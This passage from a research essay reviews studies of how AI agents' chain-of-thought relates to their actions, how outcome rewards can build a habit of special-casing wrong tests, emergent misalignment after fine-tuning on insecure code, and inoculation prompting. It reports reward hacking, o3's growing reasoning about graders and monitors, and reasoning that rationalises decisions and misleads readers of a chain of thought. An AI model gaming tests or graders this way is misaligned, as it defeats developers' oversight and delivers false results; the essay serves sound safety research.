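As a control, they pushed with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false. This flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on the direction of the push and not just on the disturbance.

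This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the decision was settled before the reasoning began. The researchers found the direction in activity from before the reasoning, but they applied the push while the model read the prompt and again at every word it wrote. Qwen3-4B also flipped more often when it reasoned than when it answered immediately (62% against 29% for pushes towards a tool on When2Call). Reasoning shouldn't affect the flip rate if it only comments on a finished decision. More likely, each sentence written under the push influences the next, so a long chain of thought gives the push more chances to change the decision.

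The model had also originally reasoned for longer about the decisions that flipped. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B towards tools on When2Call, the flipped cases had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning without the push, compared with 158 for those that didn't flip. Flipped cases had the longer original reasoning for both models, on both benchmarks and in both directions, though the difference was tiny for GLM-Z1-9B pushed towards tools on BFCL. An early leaning therefore seems to be firmer in easy cases, where the model had little to work out.

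### How the text justified the change

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using tools, it still recognized that the tool didn't fit the request, but reasoned that the user might have meant the volume function and set the volume to 100.

Pushing the model away from using tools changed what it wrote. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model would normally run the search after a few sentences. When pushed away from tools, it questioned whether the city's name needed a state, wrote almost three times as much, and finally asked the user for more details.

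Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort the changes in the text into six categories. Both assigned the same category to 161 of the flips towards a tool. In 108 of these, the model under study had invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in another 48 it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Both also assigned the same category to 88 of the flips away from a tool. Only 4 of these involved invention, and in most the model hedged at length or wavered between the two actions.

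The researchers describe the text as rationalising the flip, which suggests that the model decided first and made up reasons afterwards. But the push could instead have distorted how the model judged its options, so that the volume control looked like a more suitable tool and the text recorded this bad judgement as the model made it. People also produce sincere but poor arguments when they lean towards a conclusion. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, and because the push was artificial, it doesn't show how often either happens in ordinary use.

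On both accounts, a reader of the chain of thought would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. Similarly, the coding agent could write a tidy argument that the user must have a special reason to exclude 7, when it makes that argument only because it leans towards whatever makes tests pass.

### Preferences that change along the way

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that decisions were much less settled in another task. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid like the one Arghal and colleagues used, with a key and a locked door. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points, made the agent answer at once, and recorded the probability of each direction.

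During the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction the agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the last quarter, it had risen to 0.92. The rise was almost identical at points before the text had mentioned any direction as a possible move, so the agent wasn't just repeating an answer it had already written down.

The agent's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. A preference counted as settled if it never changed again, so the researchers could identify this point only in hindsight. Even when the agent gave its eventual direction a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change later.

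About half of the text therefore came after the decision had settled, and the agent usually wrote hundreds more tokens before stating its conclusion. The second half may still be useful. An agent that checks its route and finds it correct will keep the same preference throughout the check, so by this measure the check looks the same as padding.

The agent also seems to favor going right by default and to need more reasoning to choose another direction. When it had to answer without reasoning, the direction it would eventually choose had an average probability of 0.66 if that direction was right, but only 0.14 if it was up or down. Decisions to go right settled earliest, 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions to go down settled latest, at 61%.

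To test whether the reasoning text affects the choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different direction. The agent gave the direction from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning had this effect. The early part of a chain of thought mostly describes the grid, so the borrowed text may have worked by misinforming the agent about where it was. Instructing the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the answer in only 5.8% of cases.

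The researchers could often change the agent's choice by adding one sentence to its reasoning, in which the agent seemed to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. The agent switched to that choice every time if the direction it would otherwise have taken had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the agent's preference in 9.6% of cases.

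Changes to the network's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, and the agent made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activity over those tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Yet a decoder could predict quite well how decided the agent was from the activity in the same place, so information that is easy to read from a network can be hard to use to change its behavior, at least with the edits they tried.

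The experiments with borrowed text show that the reasoning affects the action, but not why the agent writes one line of reasoning rather than another. Learned heuristics may still shape that choice. In the formula above, the experiments test $P(a \mid s, r)$ and provide little evidence about $P(r \mid s)$.

### Walking into a wall

Reasoning can also fail to make use of something the agent knows. Okcu and colleagues define the belief–action gap as the value that an agent gives up, by its own estimates, when it picks one action over another. Let $q$ be the agent's belief about which state it is in, $T(s,a)$ the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ the value the agent places on a state. The gap is

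$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

In the worked example, the agent is unsure of its position. Averaged over the positions it might be in, going right is worth 2.47 and going up is worth 3.95, so going right is worth 1.48 less.

The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs from the network's activity and its values from its choices. On average, the gap was 0.467 when the agent answered without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs clearer. In states it had not trained on, the decoder correctly identified whether the agent was holding the key in 100% of cases before reasoning and 89.5% after. I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of the gaps, though, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the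 agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, and the researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions.

A simpler comparison points the same way. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers asked the model six questions about its surroundings: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred direction changed 682 times over the decisions they examined, and in only 14 of these changes did any of the six answers go from right to wrong or the reverse. In 161 cases, the agent switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of them all six answers stayed correct. In those cases, the agent had the local facts right and still judged its options worse than it had a moment before. (It could have been wrong about something the questions didn't cover, such as the length of a route.)

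In three cases, the agent chose to walk into a wall but correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about that direction. They asked in a separate pass through the model, so the question may have led the agent to work out something it hadn't worked out when it chose the move. Three cases are also too few to show how often this happens. Still, they are clear examples of an agent whose action conflicted with a fact it could easily state.

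### Speaking or staying silent

Tool calls and grid moves differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what makes a decision form early or late. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. In it, Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer directly or reason first, followed a group conversation and decided when to speak. When it answered directly, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it had in effect a habit of always speaking. When it reasoned first, this fell to 23.2%, but it missed 57.9% of the useful moments to speak, up from 2.6%.

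Before the reasoning began, a probe on the network's activity scored 0.664 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the tool-use probes, while a classifier given only the prompt's text scored 0.631. The activity therefore added little information about the decision beyond the prompt's text. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

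Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to output only the decision. Its decision was almost perfectly readable at the end of the prompt, where the probe scored 0.997 and the text-only classifier 0.621. The two versions shared the same task and original model but differed in the extra training and in whether they reasoned before answering. These differences were enough to move the readable decision from the end of the reasoning to the end of the prompt.

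The reasoning model did recognise early what type of thing was missing from a conversation. Each conversation in the probe tests lacked one of five types of thing that the assistant could supply, such as a correction or a definition. The probe identified the type in 50.6% of cases before the reasoning but only 33.5% at the end of it, compared with 20% for random guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This is consistent with a quick response classifying the situation and the reasoning then working out what to do about it. It could also just mean that the model had understood the conversation, since the type is a property of the input.

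The researchers cut the reasoning off halfway to test whether its content mattered, and 27.7% of the decisions changed. Neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting the reasoning must therefore come from breaking its format, which sends the model back towards its habit of speaking. The 12.6-point difference between the two is a better guide to what the first half of the reasoning contributed, and it is modest but too large to be due to chance.

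The late jump in the probe's score calls for some caution because, by the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written something close to a conclusion, and the probe may be detecting the network's representation of that text. Most of the tests also used three-line excerpts. In full conversations, the researchers found a modest sign of the decision before the reasoning, beyond what could be predicted from the words alone.

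### Why the results differ

The measurements taken before and after reasoning are as follows:

| Decision | Measure | Before reasoning | Late in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not | Probe score (0.5 is guessing) | Above 0.90 | Close to 1 |
| Which way to move in a grid | Probability of the eventual move (0.25 is guessing) | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Speak or stay silent, with reasoning | Probe score | 0.664 | 0.976 |
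| Speak or stay silent, trained to answer directly | Probe score | 0.997 | No reasoning |

Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because gpt-oss-20b appears in two of the studies. In supplementary tests, Esakkiraja and colleagues found that its tool calls were also highly predictable before it reasoned, although its early and late readings matched less often than the other two models' did. In the grid, the same model began with only a slight preference for the move it eventually made.

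The measures also differ. An interrupted answer shows what the agent would do if it had to act now, while a probe shows what an outsider can predict from the agent's internal state. The outsider might predict a change of mind before the agent has it. But this doesn't seem to be the main reason the grid decisions look unsettled, because even when Arghal and colleagues used a decoder on their grid agent before the agent began to write, the decoder got the first move wrong more than half the time.

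The task probably matters more. In the tool-use benchmarks, the prompt lists the available tools, and it is often obvious whether one fits the request, so a model can match them with a learned heuristic. In the grid, the model needs several steps to work out the right move because the route goes past walls and through a door. The tool-use probes may also have benefited from prompts that gave away the answer. Mendi and Bent checked for this with their text-only classifier, but the main analysis of tool calls has no such comparison.

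The two versions of Qwen3-8B show that training matters too. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from models that drive cars and control robots. One driving model wrote its reasoning before choosing a navigation command. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera image unchanged, the model's score for choosing the right command fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Models they then trained to choose an action first and explain it afterwards did better than both models that reasoned first and models that gave no reasoning.

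In the second design, the model writes the explanation after the action, so the explanation can't have influenced that action. It may still have helped during training, when the model learned from examples that contained both actions and explanations. The two kinds of model also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output order. It does show that a developer can choose whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its decision, and that the version with the more informative text may perform worse.

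### Predictable is not the same as settled

Suppose a probe could predict, before the coding agent had written anything, that it would add the special case for 7. The agent might already have settled on the edit, in which case its reasoning would be a commentary. But the probe might only have detected that the prompt contains a failing test, which reliably leads the agent into reasoning that ends in the special case. That reasoning would then be a necessary step, and inserting a sentence that questioned the test would change what the agent did. Predicting the edit early therefore doesn't show that the agent had already decided on it.

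Testing whether a decision is settled requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. By this test, the decisions of the grid agent and of the driving model that reasons first remain unsettled for a long time. The tool-use experiment did not include this test, because the researchers changed the network's activity and let the text follow. The tool decisions may therefore have been predictable at the start and still have depended on the reasoning.

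An agent whose decision forms late in its reasoning may still be following a habit. If the coding agent always begins by asking how to make the failing test pass, that habit can fully determine its chain of thought, which in turn fully determines the special case. A developer who reads the chain of thought will find a sensible plan for passing the test and may not notice that the agent never asked whether the test was right.

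## What reward does to the reasoning behind an action

Reward changes the probability of the reasoning behind an action as well as the probability of the action itself. A coding agent can therefore learn to consider only how to make a failing test pass, and never whether the test is right, even when every rewarded solution is honest. Training that rewards special-casing wrong tests could also produce this habit.

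### The policy gradient for an agent that reasons first

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning the agent writes, $a$ the action it then takes and $R$ the reward. The agent's average reward on this prompt is

$$J = \sum_{z,a} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)\, R(a).$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. The parameters affect $J$ only through the two probabilities. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

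$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\big(\log p(z \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over runs that the agent itself produces. Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero. Developers usually set this constant, the baseline, near the average reward on the prompt, which makes the estimate less noisy. The update is then

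$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla\big(\log p(z \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

Here $R - b$ is how much better the run went than usual. The gradient of $\log p(z \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes the agent more likely to write that reasoning given that prompt. The gradient of $\log p(a \mid x, z)$ is the change that makes it more likely to take that action after that reasoning. Both gradients are multiplied by $R - b$, so if the agent succeeds 70% of the time, a success multiplies both by +0.3 and a failure multiplies both by −0.7.

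In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise write the probability of a run as a sum over the reasoning tokens plus a sum over the answer tokens. According to *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), the popular training method GRPO gives every token in a run equal credit. When a run succeeds, a sentence that did nothing useful therefore becomes more probable along with the sentence that found the bug. Over many runs, useless sentences appear about equally often in successes and failures, so most of these changes cancel out. Overall, training reinforces reasoning that tends to accompany success, whatever else it leads to.

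When the network searches internally, there is no written reasoning $z$, so the formula has no separate term for it. The update then changes the parameters in whatever way makes the action more probable, which may not strengthen the computation that produced it. You et al. work with models that reason in vectors instead of words, and they had to construct an artificial probability for each vector before they could use reward to train the reasoning step by step.

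### How honest successes build a habit

Suppose the coding agent reasons either about what the user wants or about how to pass the tests, and starts out doing each half the time. All the tests in training are correct. The agent produces an honest, rewarded solution in 60% of runs when it reasons about what the user wants and in 80% when it reasons about the tests, perhaps because the tests specify exactly what the function should return. The remaining runs fail because of ordinary bugs.

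The agent chooses between the two by a softmax. Each has a score, or logit, $\ell_i$, and its probability is $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. If $q_i$ is the success rate that follows reasoning of type $i$, the formula for the update reduces to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i\,(q_i - J).$$

The average success rate $J$ is 0.7, which gives:

| Reasoning | Probability | Success rate | Gradient on its logit |
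|---|---|---|---|
| About the user's intent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05 |
| About passing the tests | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.05 |

With a step size of 1, one update raises the share of test-focused reasoning from 50% to 52.5%, and 33 updates raise it to about 90%. The agent has never written a dishonest solution, so none has been rewarded.

Now the agent encounters the incorrect test that treats 7 as not prime. If test-focused reasoning and reasoning about the user's intent lead to the special case as often as in the earlier example (80% and 5% of runs), those 33 updates raise the overall rate at which the agent writes the special case from 42.5% to 72.5%. The rate rises even though no hack was rewarded in training.

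Wrong tests in training would help, provided the grader caught every special case, but a few would not be enough. Suppose a fraction $w$ of training tasks contain a wrong test, and the agent earns the reward on those tasks whenever it avoids the special case. Test-focused reasoning then succeeds in a fraction $0.8 - 0.6w$ of all runs, and reasoning about intent in $0.6 + 0.35w$. The second is larger only if $w$ exceeds 21%. With wrong tests in 5% of tasks and a perfect grader, the agent would still drift towards test-focused reasoning. (It might learn to use different reasoning on the two kinds of task, but only if it could tell them apart before it began to reason.)

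Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same algebra to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They compare correct reasoning, which leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, with flawed reasoning, which does so with a smaller probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the reasoning is currently correct, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, correct reasoning has an average advantage of

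$$\frac{(1 - p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} > 0,$$

so training makes it more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof doesn't use anything about correctness except the higher success rate. Wen and colleagues themselves substitute "long" for "correct" to explain why chains of thought get longer during training, though Samineni and colleagues put the lengthening down to the equal division of credit among tokens. Substituting "test-focused" gives the coding example, where the advantage is $0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.46$, or about 0.22.

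Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can strengthen flawed reasoning if it happens to produce right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and had another model judge its reasoning. Among responses with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. A right answer earns full reward even when the reasoning is bad, so further training on these questions gives the model little incentive to correct it.

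### Training on honest solutions and getting hacks

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tried to produce reward hacking from training data that contained none. They gave GPT-4o-mini small programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. In a system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution" and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model special-cased a test 28% of the time.

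The team then removed the hacks. They sampled ten attempts at each problem to find honest ones, had a language model check the results, and searched the samples by hand, which turned up two or three special cases that the checker had missed. This left 146 examples of reasoning followed by an honest solution. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what remained, a procedure they call re-contextualisation. (Inoculation prompting does roughly the reverse, by adding a request for bad behaviour to the training prompt.)

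On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning on the same examples with the system prompt left in reduced hacking, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. The increase came from learning to produce this reasoning without the instruction that had prompted it.

Only some of the reasoning was suspicious. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers, and a test expected 10 where the right answer was 30. The model's reasoning included an argument for returning the first number in certain cases to comply with the tests, but it then wrote an ordinary, correct function. A filter that checks only the code keeps this example, and fine-tuning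 on it makes both the correct code and the argument for complying more probable.

Another explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through patterns in its output that seem unrelated to it. This works mainly between copies of the same base model, so the team used GPT-4o-mini's examples to train other OpenAI models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Those two already hacked at high rates, so they probably had less to learn from the examples' reasoning about tests than from their honest endings. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

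The team also reports that re-contextualised training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary training kept the system prompt, and a model trained that way can learn to hack when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. A more serious gap is that the team did not train on the solutions with the reasoning removed, or with the talk of tests rewritten. If hacking still rose without the reasoning, the reasoning couldn't be the cause. The results across models make that unlikely, but they come from one type of coding problem and a multiple-choice version of it.

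### From filtered samples to reinforcement learning

The experiment used fine-tuning on filtered samples, so how far its results apply to reinforcement learning depends on how similar the two methods are. Fine-tuning makes both the reasoning and the solution in each kept sample more probable. The policy gradient does the same for a run with a positive $R - b$. Samineni and colleagues show that, when the reward is simply right or wrong and every token gets equal credit, GRPO amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own filtered attempts while also making the failed attempts less probable.

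The experiment leaves out those failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with a perfect grader would penalize the reasoning that preceded every special case, and most of that reasoning was presumably test-focused. The samples also came from a model that had been told to hack. Filtering probably removed some of the most test-focused reasoning, but the rest still mentioned tests more often than the model's reasoning would have without that prompt. Reinforcement learning works on reasoning that the model produces under its ordinary prompt, where mentions of tests may be rare. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes work by Qin and Springenberg that treats fine-tuning as a loose approximation to the reinforcement learning objective. The approximation gets worse as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data, and in this experiment the two differed from the start.

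So the experiment is good evidence that honest solutions don't cancel the effect of the reasoning that comes with them. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would select test-focused reasoning. That depends, as in the worked example, on whether such reasoning succeeds more often than the alternatives. The team thinks re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

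*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Over this period, the model reasoned increasingly about how a task might be graded or monitored, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tasks of that type. In one test, reasoning about grading kept growing while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The rate of successful reward hacking in training remained very low throughout.

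The worked example predicts this pattern if reasoning about the grader helps a model find solutions that legitimately pass. OpenAI likewise suspects that such reasoning is broadly useful for getting high reward. But some hacking still occurred, at a very low rate, and even a few rewarded hacks could have an outsized influence on how the model thinks. OpenAI did not train a second o3 with the rewarded hacks removed, so the evidence that honest success is the cause remains circumstantial.

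### When the reasoning makes no difference

The policy gradient also shows when reward will fail to improve the reasoning. Suppose the agent can already see the answer in the prompt, so its chance of success is the same $q$ whatever it writes first. The baseline is then also $q$, and the average push on the reasoning is

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,(q - q)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) = 0.$$

All of the learning happens through the other term, which makes the right answer more probable whatever reasoning comes before it. Accuracy can therefore rise while the reasoning drifts.

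Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that this happens often. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for the final answer only. To measure whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off after each token $k$, forced an answer, and compared the probability $p_k$ of the model's original answer with its probability $p_T$ after the full text of $T$ tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average difference,

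$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. A score near zero means the model would have given much the same answer with almost no reasoning.

Causal importance fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it finished below 0.1. Sufficiency, which measures whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, fell in 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one task on rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never worked out an intermediate grid.

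Yu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning was unnecessary by training the model again on the same tasks and making it answer at once. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without reasoning, with an average difference of 0.05 in favour of answering at once. On the other tasks, reasoning raised final accuracy by 0.18 on average. The retraining matters because a model could also score low on causal importance if it needed its first few lines of reasoning and spent the rest checking. If the model learns equally well without any reasoning, it didn't need those first lines either.

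The model tended to use its reasoning after training on the same tasks where it had used it before, with a correlation of 0.40. For eight tasks where causal importance had ended near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Causal importance then rose to about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy rose from about 0.3 to at least 0.5. Good reasoning could therefore have helped on these tasks, but the model had learned the shortcuts available to it, and rewarding the answer did not push it towards anything better. Adding a bonus for causal importance or for sufficiency also made the reasoning more useful without reducing accuracy, though it did not help the model solve tasks it could barely do at the start.

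These are small models and fairly easy puzzles. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies the opposite case, a task that a model cannot do in a single step. The model sees the links of two separate chains in jumbled order, along with a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains that point. Rewarding only the final answer leads the model to reason along the chain link by link, provided the training data are suitable. An agent that fixes large codebases faces many problems that need several steps like this, but also many one-line edits that it could make without reasoning. Its actions may therefore depend on its written reasoning in some tasks and not in others.

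### A sense of being on the right track

Training can also change how a model evaluates its work in progress. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether its current approach is likely to succeed. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns from feedback of +1 or −1 whether it has done so. Once the player has worked out the rule, it satisfies the rule at some point in its next paragraph. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity before that point from its average activity after it, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

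The axis also matters in quite different work, where it affects whether the model keeps going or reconsiders. Activity along it was higher when the model said it was confident in an answer to a competition mathematics problem, and it dropped just before the model changed course. When the researchers increased the activity, the model backtracked less and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When they reduced it, the model backtracked more and filled its programs with rambling explanations.

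Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over others in a list. They used pairs of answers with one marked as better, and nothing in the training mentioned confidence. The preferred word produced the highest activity along the axis in 21% of trials before training, about the chance rate, and in 36.2% afterwards. The signal also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences, and this increase was about 25 times as large as the increase for words the model had not learned to prefer.

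The effect spread to work unrelated to the preference. When told to use their preferred word in function and variable names, 20 of these models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when pushed directly along the axis. Other words didn't have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word did the opposite when they had to use it. The models behaved as if naming a variable "grapefruit" made a program more likely to be correct, though the name has no bearing on correctness.

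A coding agent rewarded over thousands of runs might acquire a similar response to passing tests. The signal would rise each time the tests passed, and the agent would be less inclined to check again, even when a test was wrong. Nobody has shown this, and the study gives reasons for caution. It mainly examined one model of modest size, the training was on preferences between words, and even after training the preferred word came out on top in only about a third of trials. Raising the signal for a word in the user's list also didn't make the model choose that word more often. The axis seems to track the model's confidence in what it is doing, so these results don't show that the model had come to want grapefruit, or that a means had become an end.

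### What repeated success leaves behind

Which of these effects a coding agent shows will depend on how much reasoning its tasks require. For a routine edit, training can turn the reasoning into a habit by building the answer into the network, so that the agent no longer needs the reasoning that first found it. The agent may still write that reasoning out, since a reward for passing tests doesn't penalize extra text. For a bug it has never seen, the agent still needs to reason, and it will do so in the style that worked before.

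The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the special case for 7. If the agent still depends on its reasoning, training it to ask whether a test is right should change what it does. If the edit has become a habit, the agent could learn to write that question every time and add the special case anyway. Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two cases.

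## How the reasons given in training change what is learned

Reasons can appear in what a model writes before it acts, in the request that led to the action, in the explanation that accompanies the action, or in documents the model read at an earlier stage. Examples of the line about 7 don't by themselves favour any of the four arrangements that could produce it, but the reasons given with them sometimes do.

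### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, unasked and without warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers to such questions about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. These answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

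Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code and produced no broad misconduct. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. This didn't produce broad misconduct on the same questions either. The assistant's responses in this second dataset were identical to those in the original, so the difference must come from the reason in the request. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher, but that secretly giving it to an ordinary user suggests bad intentions.

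The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces it with incorrect advice in other fields, and finds slightly more misalignment when the errors are subtle than when they are obvious. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those fields, respectively.

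*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that even fine-tuning a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced some broad misconduct. An inference from harmful acts to harmful intentions can't explain this result by itself. The result fits more easily with the view in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that fine-tuning changes what sort of character the model plays.

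### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues developed the idea behind the teaching example into a general method called inoculation prompting. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, fine-tuned the model, and tested it without the prompt. Broad misconduct fell sharply for all three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when nobody asked for it, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misconduct that usually comes with it.

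The meaning of the prompt matters. A prompt that described the assistant's code as often containing subtle errors worked well, but a nearly identical placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

In work closer to the prime-number task, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that hard-coded the expected value to pass a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct functions under an ordinary prompt. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse. Anthropic has used inoculation in its own reinforcement learning, and Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment there.

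One way to understand the method is as a change in what an action is evidence for. Let $m$ be a motive, $a$ the action and $c$ the context, including any reasons in the prompt. An ideal observer would update on each example by

$$P(m \mid a, c) \propto P(m)\,P(a \mid m, c).$$

Suppose the observer starts out 99% sure the assistant is helpful and 1% sure it is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into the code half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. With these invented numbers, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 34%. If the user had asked for the flaw, either kind of assistant would supply it half the time, and the probability would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning may change the model in a similar direction, though it does not literally carry out this calculation.

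Tan and colleagues propose a more mechanical explanation, which doesn't require any inference about motives. Fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ of the response in each example. If the model picks its response by a softmax, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the response's logit is $1 - p$, so a prompt that raises $p$ from 1% to 90% cuts the gradient from 0.99 to 0.10. Because the prompt already makes the response likely, training changes the model less, and less of the change spreads to other situations.

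This predicts that the prompts that best bring out a behaviour before training will also inoculate best against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, yet several inoculated well. That model had not learned to follow instructions, and it may have learned to follow the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning. Surprise at the start of training therefore can't fully explain inoculation.

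### Behaviour that comes back

An inoculated model can learn more than to do as the prompt asks, and may behave badly without being asked to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and the model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that told it to be a truth-seeking AI. The same system prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code. Even after training on the teaching dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, though it gave almost none to ordinary questions.

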